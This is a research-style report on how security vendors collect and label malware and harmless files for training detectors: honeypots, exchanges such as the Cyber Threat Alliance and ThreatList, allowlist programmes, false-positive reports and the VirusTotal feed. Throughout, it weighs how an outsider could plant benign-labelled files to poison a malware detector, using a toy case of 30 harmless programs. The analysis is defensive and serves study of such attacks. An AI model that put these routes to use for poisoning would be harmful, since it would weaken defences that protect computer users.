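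A spam trap is a honeypot for email. Its operator sets up addresses that no real person uses and collects the attachments that arrive. Security Affairs reported that MalwareBazaar, a free malware exchange, offered samples from spam-trap messages when it launched. A crawler instead visits web pages, follows links and downloads the programs it finds, so whoever controls a page chooses the file that the crawler gets.

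The type of honeypot largely determines what it collects. *Descriptor* (2026) presents 72 hours of data from three types running on cloud servers. Dionaea mostly attracted attacks on Windows file sharing, while SentryPeer attracted attacks on internet telephony. The third, Cowrie, imitates a machine that accepts remote logins. It runs on very modest hardware. In April 2025, Ambrozkiewicz, a student intern at a security training institute, caught Linux malware by running Cowrie on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

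### What a honeypot records

*Attacks Come to Those Who Wait* (Munteanu, Suriyanarayanan and colleagues, 2025) is the longest recent measurement. It covers 221 identical Cowrie honeypots in 55 countries, run by the Global Cyber Alliance, a non-profit. The honeypots accepted the username "root" with any password except "root". Over 33 months they logged 546 million sessions over SSH, a protocol for controlling a computer remotely, from more than 850,000 internet addresses. In 163 million of those, the intruder got in and typed at least one command.

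For each session, the honeypot recorded the visitor's internet address, the times, the login details, every command and the web address of anything a command downloaded. A honeypot operator can therefore see how a file arrived and what the intruder tried to do with it. VirusTotal's partners had little more than a location and the ciphered identifier.

The address a honeypot records may belong to a hijacked computer, so it doesn't identify the attacker. The record doesn't show the attacker's purpose either, because someone who broke in to plant a crafted file could leave much the same trail as someone who wanted to infect the machine. Munteanu and colleagues found that some attackers search for honeypots, and an attacker who can recognise one could choose to leave a file there. *An Automated and Comprehensive Framework for IoT Botnet Detection and Analysis (IoT-BDA)*, a 2021 study, demonstrated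 deliberate delivery on a small scale. The researchers obtained the source code of several botnets (programs that take over many devices) and used them to attack their own honeypots on a closed network. Every botnet found and attacked each honeypot.

Honeypots deliver few distinct files compared with public uploads. The 221 honeypots produced just over 16,000 file hashes, or about 16 a day, a tiny fraction of VirusTotal's intake. This honeynet kept only the hashes, and it missed some files because of how the intruders transferred them. The honeypots in the IoT-BDA study kept the files themselves and collected 9,306 samples, of which 4,168 were unique.

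Munteanu, Saidi and colleagues (2023) found in *Fifteen Months in the Life of a Honeyfarm* that even the honeypots that captured the most files captured only 5% of the total. A file's appearance at only one honeypot is therefore no sign that someone planted it to mislead a vendor.

Files collected directly by a honeypot still need labels, which may come from an outside service. *HoneyIoT* (2023), which describes decoys that imitate household devices, relied solely on VirusTotal to classify the files they caught. Its imitation router in the United States collected 780 files, 79 of which VirusTotal could not identify.

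A vendor could avoid this step by labelling everything from a honeypot as malicious, but intruders may also bring harmless tools. This policy would also let an intruder put a harmless program into the malicious class, which defamation requires. The 30 harmless programs in the toy case, however, need to reach the benign class, and a vendor has little reason to look for goodware in a honeypot.

### How vendors trade files

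Some vendors have bilateral agreements to send each other what they find. *Threat intelligence sharing between cybersecurity vendors*, a study from Tel Aviv University, maps the relationships that vendors have announced. It treats them as cooperation between competitors, because the shared information is close to what each company sells. The map would not include agreements that vendors keep private.

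Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit exchange for security companies, share technical data about attacks through an automated platform. Palo Alto Networks' *We Can’t Do It Alone* reports that they share about 11 million "observables" a month. These include hashes, IP addresses and web addresses as well as files, so the figure is not a count of samples that someone could train on.

Jenkins (2022), writing as the alliance's chief analytic officer, describes its rules in *Threat intelligence Sharing in Practice*. Members must share data and context, and an algorithm scores what they send. Members who score above a threshold get access to everything the others have shared. The alliance allows no anonymous submissions and tags each contribution with the member's name. The Hans India (2017) reported a daily minimum contribution, while SOCRadar, an affiliate member, describes a weekly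 one.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body, runs two exchanges. The larger is the Real-Time Threat List. AMTSO (2025) reports that the list receives about 75,000 new samples a month from vendors, national computer emergency teams and independent researchers, and that about 90% turn out to be malicious. That leaves roughly 7,500 a month that members could not verify as malware, though AMTSO says it contacts contributors who send low-value samples.

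The smaller exchange is ThreatList, for malware that contributors have seen in real attacks or on customers' devices. Under AMTSO's *ThreatList License Agreement* (2023), an applicant spends about a month submitting samples to a separate test system, and a board then votes on whether to admit the applicant. Existing contributors can challenge a sample, and an applicant should have fewer than 20% of its samples challenged. The board may waive these requirements. AMTSO takes no responsibility for whether a listed file is malware.

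MalwareBazaar is open to a wider public. According to abuse.ch's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, it holds more than 1.1 million samples and has over 500 daily consumers. Spamhaus, abuse.ch's partner organisation, explains that submitters need an account. Under the submission policy, they are responsible for confirming that a file is malware, and abuse.ch may ban those who repeatedly break the rules. abuse.ch also says that MalwareBazaar samples influence Spamhaus's list of malicious file hashes, which email systems use for filtering.

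One commercial feed, ReversingLabs' *New exploit or CVE samples in the wild (daily) (TCF-0204)*, is a daily list of new files that attack software flaws. Each record contains two hashes and a description of the file type. Customers can restrict the list to files available for download. ReversingLabs says it collected the files in the wild but has no information on their targets or how common they are.

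Not every service passes files on. Recorded Future says it does not redistribute files uploaded to its sandbox, although it may share their hashes with partners.

### Copies that look like confirmation

Suppose vendor A receives a crafted file from one customer's computer, and A's automation wrongly marks the file as malicious. A sends the file to an exchange. Vendor B considers A careful, so it accepts the verdict and passes the file on under its own name. Vendor C now has the same verdict from two respected companies. Neither has told C that the evidence came from one computer, so C may trust the verdict more than A had reason to.

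Copying between antivirus engines can greatly weaken a voting rule. If five engines each have a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless program and judge it independently, the chance that all five flag it is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The chance rises to 1% if one engine judges the program and the other four copy its result. Real engines probably fall between these two cases, since they can make similar mistakes without copying.

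EMBER2024 partly addressed this problem by requiring five engines without known business ties. But two unrelated companies can buy the same feed, and anyone reading their verdicts may not be able to tell that they share a source. *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (Galloway, Chang and colleagues, 2026) warns that resharing labels can create an "illusion of consensus", and advises researchers to account for these dependencies when choosing detection thresholds.

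They also describe how a file's history can disappear even when nobody copies a verdict. One vendor runs a program and extracts a second file that it created. Another vendor then analyses and shares the second file, and the link between the two files often gets lost. Anyone who receives only the second file cannot check whether it came from malware or from an ordinary installer.

Vendors may repeat each other less than this suggests. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (2026) found that the overlap between vendors' published threat intelligence was typically low. Its results concern reports, not samples, so they provide little evidence of how often engines copy labels. If overlap is low, a recipient with only one source for a file avoids a false consensus but also lacks a second opinion.

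### Rules about a file's origin

An exchange can reduce the problem by requiring members to say where they found each file. C could then see that A's file came from one computer and give it less weight, or at least recognise that B had added no new evidence. Microsoft researchers proposed a sourcing rule in 2013, but current exchanges have only partly adopted such requirements.

| Exchange | Main contribution rule | Published rule on origin |
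|---|---|---|
| Cyber Threat Alliance | Minimum amount of data, scored by an algorithm | Members must supply context, which can include the victim's country and industry |
| ThreatList | About 20 samples a day, at least 20% of them new to the list | Samples must come from the contributor's own internal sources |
| Real-Time Threat List | AMTSO members are encouraged to send 200 malicious samples a day for full access | None in AMTSO's announcement |
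| MalwareBazaar | Confirmed malware no more than 10 days old | None in the submission policy |
| ReversingLabs' exploit feed | The company supplies the files | No origin field in the daily records |

ThreatList comes closest to preventing second-hand samples. It also bars members from passing its data to multi-scanners, so a shared file can't return by that route looking like a new discovery. These restrictions reduce copying, but a contributor's own sources may include customers' computers and honeypots, and an outsider can still put files on both.

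A member of the alliance could presumably meet its context requirement without saying where it got a file. Malware names and the dates of first and last sighting also count as context, and Palo Alto Networks gives an average of only three pieces per observable. Jenkins adds that automated processes often ignore the context that members share, and an origin field would not help a training pipeline that never read it.

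Members also have good reasons to withhold details. A victim's country, industry and date of infection may be enough to identify them, and some customers do not allow vendors to share samples from their networks. Jenkins says that some members protect confidentiality by sharing only indicators they have seen at several customers. As a side effect, this practice would keep out a file planted on one computer, along with rare malware.

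The Internet Governance Project's *Beyond Borders* (2026) proposes a more thorough record, in which each company that handles a piece of threat intelligence signs a statement of where it came from and how the company analysed it. Recipients could then tell a new analysis from a copied verdict and detect later tampering, but the signatures could not prove that the first company had interpreted the file correctly. The project says nobody has yet worked out who would govern such a system across hostile countries.

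### Bans on foreign security software

In January 2026, Chinese authorities told domestic companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point, according to a Reuters report in Aaj News (*Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software*, 2026). Reuters relied on unnamed sources and could not establish how many companies had received the notice. Bloomberg, whose report The Edge Singapore republished, said it had seen the directive and that companies had to replace the products by the first half of 2026. The stated concern was that the software could send sensitive data abroad.

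The evidence for the directive is therefore fairly good. The Internet Governance Project argues that it threatens the exchange of samples, pointing out that the United States had already banned Kaspersky and that each ban narrows what defenders can see. Neither news agency mentions exchange agreements. On its face, the directive would not stop a Chinese vendor from trading files with an American one or uploading them to VirusTotal.

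If Chinese companies remove Palo Alto Networks' products, the company would get fewer files and less telemetry directly from machines in China to train on or to share with the rest of the Cyber Threat Alliance. It might get some of the missing malware through intermediaries, but it would know less about where each file came from. Harmless Chinese business software would be harder to replace, because the exchanges described here deal mainly in malware. A detector trained with few such programs in its benign class could produce more false positives on them.

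## Harmless files: app stores, download sites, allowlists and error reports

Exchanges and honeypots supply vendors with malware, but a detector also needs harmless files to learn from. Vendors can get these from software publishers, app stores, download sites and customers who report false detections. Outsiders can contribute to most of these sources, though the checks vary widely.

An attacker who wants a detector to classify their malware as benign usually has to plant files that get labelled benign, because planted files labelled malicious would train the model to treat their shared pattern as a sign of malware. The planted files can be harmless, like the 30 programs in the toy case, or malware that the labelling process missed.

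A model can also learn to rely on an irrelevant pattern without any attack. Researchers often take their benign files from a copy of Windows. *Mal2GCN* (2021), which describes an experimental detector, warns that a model trained this way might only check for simple features such as the word "Microsoft" in a file. An attacker could then evade it by adding that word to malware. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) cites earlier work in which such a model learned to classify everything not from Microsoft as malware.

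### Why goodware is hard to collect

Researchers use Windows files because there are few easy alternatives. Harmless programs are harder to collect than malware because they mostly stay where someone installed them, while malware spreads to new machines by itself and volunteers upload it to public collections. In 2020 the survey reported no known studies of how varied benign collections were or how best to get a representative one. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) still describes a shortage of such research.

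Copyright is another obstacle. *EMBER* (2018), the research dataset that preceded EMBER2024, contains hashes, labels and extracted features instead of the programs, partly because copyright law often prevents researchers from sharing benign programs. According to *A Research and Development Portfolio of GNN Centric Malware Detection* (2025), the problem is especially serious for system files and programs from app stores. Copyright mainly affects people who want to publish a dataset, since a vendor can keep its collection private. The 2020 survey names companies with private data as the main exception to the reliance on Windows files.

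*A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* suggests that contributors may hold back files they know to be benign because these are more likely to contain private data. Even freely available software takes work to collect, since publishers usually offer an installer rather than the program it installs. *Detecting Malware with Information Complexity* (2015) used executables copied from two Windows 7 machines because installing programs and collecting the installed files was too laborious.

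### Publishers, stores and download sites

Files taken from an operating system are the hardest for an outsider to influence. VirusTotal has an internal service, HashDB, that extracts files from operating-system images and updates. A file gets into HashDB because a known company shipped it, so an attacker would first have to get it into that company's release. These files are therefore trustworthy on average, but they cover only a small part of the software that people use.

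Digital signatures extend this kind of trust to other publishers. A signature identifies who published a program and shows that nobody has changed it since. In an older blog post, Microsoft explains that it uses a certificate's reputation to judge the files signed with it, and uses those files to judge the certificate. If one file turns out to be malware, every file signed with that certificate inherits the bad reputation. However, a signature does not show that a program is harmless, and only 3.7% of the Windows program files in the VirusTotal study were signed.

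App stores accept programs from outside developers and check them before or after publication. Microsoft says in the same post that apps in its store are "trusted and Microsoft-verified" and that publishing there is the best way to avoid a wrong detection. A store's review can remove harmful apps, but it would have no reason to reject the 30 programs in the toy case.

Android researchers often get harmless apps from AndroZoo, a University of Luxembourg collection that gathers apps from Google's store and several other markets. Anyone who can publish in one of those markets can therefore get an app into the collection. AndroZoo records how many VirusTotal engines flag each app, and researchers decide how many flags an app can have and still be labeled benign.

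Download sites offer a wider variety of programs than a copy of Windows. The Mal2GCN researchers wrote a crawler to collect programs from several of these sites, including freewarefiles, so that their model would not simply learn to recognise Microsoft's software. A crawler takes whatever a site offers, so the site's own rules are the first check on the files. Package repositories, where programmers share code for others to build on, are often more open than download sites. Anyone with an account can publish on PyPI, the main repository for Python, without prior review. A vendor that took goodware from either kind of site would need to check the files itself.

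Reference lists record known software. The best known is the National Software Reference Library (NSRL), which NIST runs with support from law enforcement. According to VirusTotal's *Introducing 'Known Distributors'* (2021), the library collects software from various sources and compiles profiles of the files in it. VirusTotal's *nsrl_info*, the documentation for a data field it has since retired, called the library's files "whitelisted files". The library's method doesn't fully support that term, because a match shows that a file belongs to a catalogued product, which could still be a hacking tool.

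ReversingLabs' *File reputation* separates these two questions better. The company calls a file "known" if no antivirus engine it trusts detects the file and none of its own threat signatures match. It presumes such files are benign, but also rates their source from 0 (most trusted) to 5. Files rated 0 to 2 come from prominent software vendors, while files rated 4 or 5 come from sources ReversingLabs does not trust. A customer who built a benign class from every "known" file would include files from untrusted sources, but could use the rating to exclude them.

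### Allowlist programmes for developers

Some antivirus vendors invite software companies to send in programs before release, so that their products won't block them. The vendor adds approved programs to an allowlist, a list of files or publishers that its products treat as safe.

Broadcom's *Proactive Whitelisting Program Frequently Asked Questions* describes the whitelisting program for Symantec products, which Broadcom now owns. AVG's *Whitelisting Program* and Kaspersky's *Allowlist Program* are similar. Trend Micro's *Goodware Resource and Information Database (GRID)* collects files that the company considers good, and software publishers can join as partners. ESET sends applicants a questionnaire.

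| Programme | Who may take part | What the vendor asks for or checks | Stated use of the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Customers with a premium contract | Validates the data, and disables accounts that submit malware | Clean-file database and reputation service, to prevent false positives |
| AVG | Mainly software developers, with a company email address | Analysts look for malicious or unwanted behaviour | Set of approved files, which AVG may share with other security companies |
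| Trend Micro | Registered partners | Partners promise reasonable efforts to keep malware out | Only to stop its products from flagging the partner's software |
| Kaspersky | Customers, vendors and developers | An expert evaluation | Allowlist, to prevent false positives |
| ESET | Software developers | Company address, product details and digital signatures | Allowlist |

These programmes check identity much more carefully than a public scanner does. AVG ignores requests from free email services and asks for a file that connects the applicant to the company. But none of the checks would catch a registered company that submitted harmless programs sharing an unusual pattern, because analysts would look for harmful behaviour and find none.

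It is less clear that such programs would reach a training set. Broadcom uses submitted data in "internal processes to mitigate false positives", which could include training. Trend Micro's terms limit its use of the files to preventing detections of the partner's software. Training on the files as benign examples might serve that purpose, but the terms do not mention it. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, says it adds allowlisted programs to its training or testing data so that later models classify them as safe.

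An allowlist entry can also let malware past the product even if the detection model is sound. Broadcom usually lists one file at a time by its hash, so a new version needs a new submission. It also offers to list the signer, which extends trust to everything signed with the same certificate, including files Broadcom has never received. AVG does this only for a limited number of signatures, from developers with a clean record.

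Microsoft's *Software developer FAQ* says the company does not accept files from developers for its known list, but that signing programs consistently helps its researchers identify their source. This sometimes gets a program onto the known list quickly and, far less often, gets the signing certificate onto a list of trusted publishers.

AVG has the right to share files and may tell other companies that the files are virus-free. Benign labels can then pass from vendor to vendor, with the same risk of false confirmation as copied malware verdicts.

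### VirusTotal's trusted-source scheme

In 2015 VirusTotal tried to do something similar for all its antivirus partners. Very large software companies would share details of the files they distribute. When an engine flagged one of those files, VirusTotal would notify the engine's vendor and leave the detection out of the count in its public report. It also tagged these files when it sent them to antivirus companies, so that vendors could ignore mistaken detections instead of copying them.

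Microsoft was at first the only participant in VirusTotal's project to remediate false positives. The project excluded companies that made adware or potentially unwanted programs. VirusTotal reported that vendors had fixed more than 6,000 false positives after one week. Virus Bulletin noted in *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (2015) that an existing industry project, the Clean file Metadata eXchange, had the same general aim.

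In 2021 VirusTotal combined the trusted-source files with HashDB, the NSRL and a service called VirusTotal Monitor under a broader label, Known Distributors. The label names the companies and products that a file belongs to, and VirusTotal still documents it as *known_distributors*. Google Threat Intelligence, a related paid service, has a separate "legitimate_software" field for files that it considers benign and associates with a trusted distributor.

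VirusTotal Monitor is the part most open to smaller developers. It launched on 19 June 2018, according to *VirusTotal Monitor Looks to Reduce Security False Positives* (Kerner, 2018). A developer uploads its programs to a private collection, and VirusTotal scans them periodically with the latest version of each engine. According to VirusTotal's *Antivirus Partners*, staff verify account holders first, and a vendor receives a file only if its own engine flags it. The vendor then decides whether the detection was a mistake. SecurityBrief Asia reported that VirusTotal did not consider the service an automatic way onto an allowlist.

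Monitor is therefore a poor way to plant harmless files that no engine flags. If no engine flagged the toy case's 30 programs, VirusTotal would not send them to any vendor through Monitor. Files that an engine wrongly flagged would reach that engine's vendor, along with the name of the company that uploaded them.

### What a false-positive report changes

Most users who find a false positive have to report it to the vendor. VirusTotal cannot remove an engine's detection, and its page *I am experiencing a false positive* directs complaints to the company behind the engine. Vendors take these reports seriously. AV-Comparatives (2025), which tests antivirus products, notes that one customer's report can cause significant engineering and support work.

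Almost anyone can file an error report, though Microsoft says submitters must sign in. Microsoft's *Submit a file for malware analysis* page accepts files up to 50 MB, and submitters are asked what they believe the file is. They can choose when Microsoft should delete it, but if several users send the same file, Microsoft keeps it until the latest date they chose. Automated systems scan the file immediately, and an analyst makes the final decision if nobody has already made one. Microsoft gives priority to files found on many computers and to paying business customers, so a rare program from an unknown person may have to wait.

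Elastic, another security vendor, lets people who are not its customers submit reports through a form, but does not guarantee that it will act on them.

Analysts at Microsoft and WithSecure examine submitted files, and the submitter's opinion does not decide the outcome. Vendors typically correct a false positive by issuing a signature update, according to *Security Software False Positives* (2026), a Defender employee's post on the blog text/plain. This fixes the detection without necessarily changing a model. ReversingLabs researches the software and its vendor, changes its own classification and notifies the antivirus companies whose engines flagged the file. It may also adjust how it treats certificates and related files, so one complaint can affect more than one file.

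Some vendors do add corrected files to their training data. CrowdStrike first corrects a wrong detection through its cloud service, then includes the file in the next retraining of its model. Elastic responded in much the same way when jedikeeper complained on its public forum in the post *False Positive*. A member of its malware team replied, through a colleague, that the file was benign, that they had marked it, and that the model's next training, the following month, would include it.

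These two accounts are unusually direct evidence that outsiders can affect commercial training data. One person's complaint led Elastic to give a file a new label and plan to include it in a training run. The reply does not show that the run took place, or that the file changed how the model judged anything else. The route is also narrow, because the file must first trigger a detection and the vendor must then accept that it is harmless. An attacker could write a harmless program that meets both conditions.

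Microsoft tells business customers that classifying alerts as true or false "helps train Defender for Endpoint". Their answers may become labels for a machine learning model, or Microsoft may only use them to tune its rules. If they do become labels, it matters whether an analyst checks them first.

A vendor could also let each customer correct a model locally. Raff (2020), in *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives*, proposed a way to patch a detector after release. In a related talk, Filar and Raff considered the case where a user "corrects" a detection that was right, which could ruin the model. Their safeguard uses a compact summary of the original training data to estimate how much the patch has changed the model's overall accuracy. It should catch a disastrous correction, but a patch that affects only files with a rare pattern might barely change the estimate.

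Error reports can also give a vendor its first sign of an attack. Attackers have deliberately caused false positives, which may show up as a sudden group of complaints about similar harmless files.

### Files that no engine detects

Vendors cannot get enough goodware from trusted publishers and error reports to represent everything their customers run. They could also take files from VirusTotal and treat those with no detections as benign, but some such files are malicious. Google Threat Intelligence's *False Positive Contacts* warns users that "0/60 doesn't always mean good", and the study of VirusTotal's feed gives a rough idea of how often this happens.

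*A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* covers reports from December 2020 to December 2021, including reports on 209.6 million files new to the site. The researchers looked for files that had no detections in their first scan but at least four in the last report they collected. They found 637,000 and excluded 37,000 whose results changed within five minutes of the file first appearing. The remaining 600,000 made up 0.3% of all new files.

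That percentage isn't quite the error rate of the rule, because it also counts files that engines flagged at once, and because for the first eleven months the researchers kept only reports with at least one detection. In the final month they kept every report. About a million new files arrived each day that month, and 53% of them were undetected at first. At that rate, roughly 200 million new files a year would start undetected, and 600,000 is again about 0.3% of them. A benign class of a million such files would contain about 3,000 that several engines later flagged.

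The true number is probably higher. The researchers had only one report for 82% of files, so they could have missed later detections. They also grouped files by structure and found another 190,000 that still had no detections but belonged to groups in which several engines flagged most of the files. The researchers describe these as likely malicious but did not confirm each one.

The errors are also unevenly spread. PDFs made up about 5% of the feed but 11% of the files that engines flagged late. In one family of malicious Office macros, 9.3% of the files had no detections at first. A model trained on early labels could therefore learn that some traits of that family are harmless. This can happen without anyone planning it, although malware authors do use VirusTotal to check whether engines detect their files, and revise those that are caught.

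A vendor that waited a week before labelling files could have avoided about half of these mistakes, because the median time for a file to go from no detections to at least four was seven days. Only 12% changed within a day. The mean was 23.8 days, which suggests that some files took much longer. These figures may overstate how long engines take to detect the files, since the feed contains a new verdict only after someone resubmits the file or requests another scan. A vendor that rescanned its own files could see new detections sooner.

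Waiting also has a drawback, because a vendor that adopted EMBER2024's 30-day rule for benign files would leave out a month of new software. AV-Comparatives reports in *False Alarm Test March 2025* (2025) that vendors already sometimes excuse a false alarm by saying that the program was too new and still awaiting allowlisting. Training on fresh malware and month-old benign files could lead to more of these false alarms, because the model might learn to treat signs of a recent release as signs of malware.

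As a compromise, a vendor can train on provisional labels and correct them before the next run. Malware that entered the benign class on Monday might then leave it the following week, once the engines detected it. The 30 programs in the toy case would stay because their benign labels are correct.

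## Measurements of what the file streams contain

The effect of a planted file depends partly on the other files that arrive with it. Two research teams have studied these files in detail. One tracked VirusTotal's file feed through 2021 and compared it with reports from an antivirus vendor's customers. The other analyzed the files that a large security company received on one day in 2015. Both sets of measurements are old, and neither team could observe which files anyone used to train a model.

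### A year of the VirusTotal feed

VirusTotal sells a feed of reports on the files its engines scan and advertises the feed as a way to find intrusions that a company missed at first. Subscribers can also download any file submitted in the past seven days, so a vendor could use the feed to collect training data.

*A Deep Dive into the VirusTotal File Feed* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the feed and revises some numbers in its preprint, *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*. The researchers fetched new reports every minute from 21 December 2020 to 20 December 2021, and collected 328 million reports on 235 million different files. They did not download the files, so they knew only what was in each file's report, which gave its hashes, type, name, dates, any signature, and the engines' verdicts.

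Only the last month of data covers the whole stream, because before then the researchers skipped reports without a detection to save space. Their collection system also failed several times, once for almost four weeks, so the year's totals are somewhat low.

In the last month, about 1.03 million files a day were new to VirusTotal. The published version gives 1.09 million because it leaves out the first two days of full collection. No engine detected anything in 51% of the reports. The preprint gives 85% in one place, which does not fit its own daily averages. When the new files arrived, at least four engines flagged 41% of them, one to three flagged 6%, and none flagged the rest.

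Windows programs and libraries made up two thirds of the files collected over the year. JavaScript came next with 9%, followed by web pages and PDFs with about 5% each and Android apps with 3%. The researchers kept so few undetected files that the types engines flag most often are overrepresented.

Van Liebergen and colleagues recommend the feed as a source of both malicious and harmless files for training detectors, but they did not investigate whether any vendor uses it for this. They also did not analyse who submitted the files, so their figures combine security companies' bulk uploads with strangers' uploads and provide only limited evidence about outsiders.

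### Nineteen million files from one family

The researchers sorted the files by family using AVClass, which compares the names different engines give a file and picks the most likely family. It named a family for 64% of the files. The largest family was berbew, with 19,371,273 files, or about 53,000 a day. Berbew is Windows malware that gives an outsider access to the infected computer. Security companies call this type of malware a backdoor, but it is unrelated to the backdoors that poisoning can put in a model.

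Berbew accounts for about 8% of the files the researchers collected. Its share of the whole feed was probably closer to 4 or 5%, because about half of the files in the feed are undetected and the researchers skipped those for most of the year.

Van Liebergen and colleagues attribute the size of the top families to polymorphism. Each altered copy of the malware has a new hash, so it counts as a new file. Seven of the ten largest Windows families were worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, or viruses, which copy themselves into other programs. The researchers do not discuss berbew's growth separately, but polymorphism would explain it too. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone produced these files to influence a detector.

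The ten largest families supplied 66.6 million files, or 43% of the Windows files collected, so a vendor that picked Windows malware from this feed at random would get about that share of its files from them. The researchers say that a few polymorphic families do not dominate the feed, which is fair as a description of its variety, since 4,900 families had at least 100 files each.

So a sudden flood of similar files is weak evidence of poisoning. Such floods also give vendors a reason, apart from poisoning, to discard near-copies before training, and doing so would remove many of an attacker's near-copies too.

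For most file types, VirusTotal computes a structural hash from features such as a program's sections and the outside functions it uses, so files with different bytes can share one. About 220 million files in the preprint's study had a structural hash, but there were only 17.4 million different values. Removing near-copies by keeping one file for each value would have cut these files by 92%. The researchers tested this kind of grouping on two older malware collections with known families, and the groups were about 99% pure for Windows and 95% pure for Android. How strictly commercial vendors remove near-copies is unknown.

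### The same year on customers' computers

The researchers compared the feed with telemetry from a large antivirus vendor. IMDEA Software (2023), the institute where two of them worked, identifies the vendor as Gen Digital, formerly NortonLifeLock. They studied the reputation queries that the antivirus product sent from tens of millions of Windows computers whose owners had agreed to share data. As with the feed, they had no copies of the files.

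| | VirusTotal feed | Vendor's telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Different files in the last month | 39.8 million | 686.5 million |
| Detected as malicious in the last month | 14.8 million (37%) | 1.9 million (0.3%) |
| Detected as malicious over the year | 187.0 million | 12.9 million |
| What counts as detected | At least four engines flag the file | The vendor's own engine raises an alert |

In the last month, the telemetry covered 17 times as many files as the feed, but the feed contained nearly eight times as much detected malware. For the whole year, the published paper puts the feed's detected malware at 16 to 17 times the telemetry's, although its counts give about 14 to 16 times, depending on how many engines must flag a file. The researchers suggest that this is because customers' computers mostly hold rare harmless files and people tend to upload files they already find suspicious.

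Part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted. The feed included files of any type, and up to 70 engines checked each one, while the telemetry included only files that one particular engine detected on Windows computers.

The feed and the telemetry had very few malicious files in common. The telemetry was too large for a full comparison, so van Liebergen and colleagues searched it only for the feed's Windows files that had at least one detection. They found 3.8 million, which they report as 1.8% of the feed's detected files. For files with at least four detections, the share was 1.2%. Both percentages are a little low because the totals include detected files of types that the researchers did not look up. The 3.8 million files are 2.5% of the 151.7 million Windows files they did look up.

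Of the vendor's 12.9 million detected files, 11.9 million did not appear in the feed that year. The researchers checked a random million of these against VirusTotal's full records, and 89.1% had never been submitted. If that holds for the rest, about 82% of the malware this vendor detected had never reached VirusTotal. The researchers suggest that vendors share only some of their malware with the site, but had no information on how this vendor decided what to share.

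Given these figures, a typical file planted on VirusTotal is unlikely to also appear in such a vendor's telemetry, so an outsider who wanted to influence both would usually have to reach each separately. But the telemetry contained only hashes, so it does not show that the vendor had copies of those millions of unshared files or could have trained on them.

The researchers also counted two files as a match only if they were identical. Two copies of the same polymorphic worm would usually not match, so the percentages may underestimate how much the datasets have in common.

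The same problem affects comparisons between families. Berbew files from the feed turned up on fewer than 2,000 of the vendor's computers. Winactivator was on the most computers, 2.0 million, even though the researchers found only 10,871 of its files in both datasets. It and the rest of the telemetry's top ten were potentially unwanted programs, a category that includes adware. Infected computers may have held other berbew copies that nobody uploaded, which this method would miss. Even so, the contrast is large enough to show that a family's file count is a poor guide to how many people it affects.

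Vendors have a reason to use both sources, because each receives some files sooner than the other. Among malicious files that appeared in both datasets and were new to VirusTotal, 61% reached a customer's computer first and 39% reached VirusTotal first. The median delay for VirusTotal was 4.4 hours. The mean was 21 days, because 12% of the files arrived there at least three months late.

### One day at a security company

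The second study, *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018), examined everything new that a large security company received through its feeds on 18 November 2015. The paper does not name the company, but it was evidently Cisco, where two of the three researchers worked. The study used a Wednesday in the busiest week of that quarter, so the total is higher than on an average day.

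The company received 1,261,882 new files from up to 17 sources, including national emergency teams, malware trackers, other vendors, customers' submissions and VirusTotal. The researchers left out telemetry from customers' computers, mainly for privacy. In most cases the company could not tell how a file had originally been collected.

| Type of file | Number | Share of the day's intake |
|---|---|---|
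| Documents, web pages, media and other data | 617,542 | 48.9% |
| Firmware components | 264,936 | 21.0% |
| Windows libraries | 205,573 | 16.3% |
| Windows programs | 172,612 | 13.7% |
| Other program files | 1,219 | 0.1% |

Firmware, the software that starts a computer before Windows loads, would not normally make up a fifth of a malware feed, as it does in this table. When the researchers asked VirusTotal about it, they learned that the site had recently launched a firmware analysis service, uploaded a large number of firmware images and asked vendors to do the same. VirusTotal's decision had changed the composition of another organisation's intake within weeks. The researchers do not say whether any of that firmware reached a training set.

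About 90% of the day's files were also on VirusTotal, and most of them had first appeared there that day or the day before. Some of the company's other sources also routinely sent their files to VirusTotal, so the 17 sources were not all independent. In the comparison with telemetry, by contrast, most of the malware the vendor detected had never been on VirusTotal. How much of a vendor's data passes through VirusTotal therefore depends heavily on whether the vendor can collect files from customers' computers.

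Among the Windows programs, old self-varying malware was even more prominent than in the later study. Allaple, a worm that makes different copies of itself on each machine it infects, accounted for 54,097 files, or 31%. Virut, a virus that inserts itself into other programs, accounted for another 16,328. Each harmless program it infects becomes a new malicious file. Both families were around ten years old at the time.

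About 27,000 of the other programs, or 16% of all the Windows programs, did not run properly in a sandbox because they were corrupted, lacked a component, crashed or waited for someone to click a button. A detector that reads files without running them could still train on these programs, but the sandbox would give a vendor little help in labeling them.

Harmless programs were the hardest to identify. Only 25 of the 172,612 programs matched VirusTotal's internal list of known harmless files. Automatic sorting handled about 85% of the programs, and Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues asked six malware analysts to examine samples of the remaining 26,192. From the analysts' answers, they estimated that 63% to 72% of the 26,192 were benign. The analysts usually relied on antivirus verdicts and sandbox reports, and called a file benign if they found nothing wrong with it, which the researchers acknowledge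 is not proof.

The software grouped programs that behaved alike in the sandbox. Under one automatic rule, the researchers treated a whole group as probably benign if it had no clear family name, fewer than three engines flagged each file, and none of the files behaved very suspiciously. The 30 harmless programs in the toy case would meet this rule if they were active enough in the sandbox for the software to group them. However, the researchers used the rule to decide which files analysts should examine first, and never trained a detector on the results. The company did not allow them to describe its own pipeline.

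### More recent volumes

VirusTotal's staff reported two million samples a day in 2025, almost the same figure that both research teams quote from its public statistics in earlier years, so the total may not have grown much. The number of new files is probably lower. In late 2021 the feed averaged about 1.8 million reports a day, including repeat submissions and rescans, and only about 1.1 million of the files were new. If the proportions are still similar, two million samples a day would include 1.2 to 1.4 million new files.

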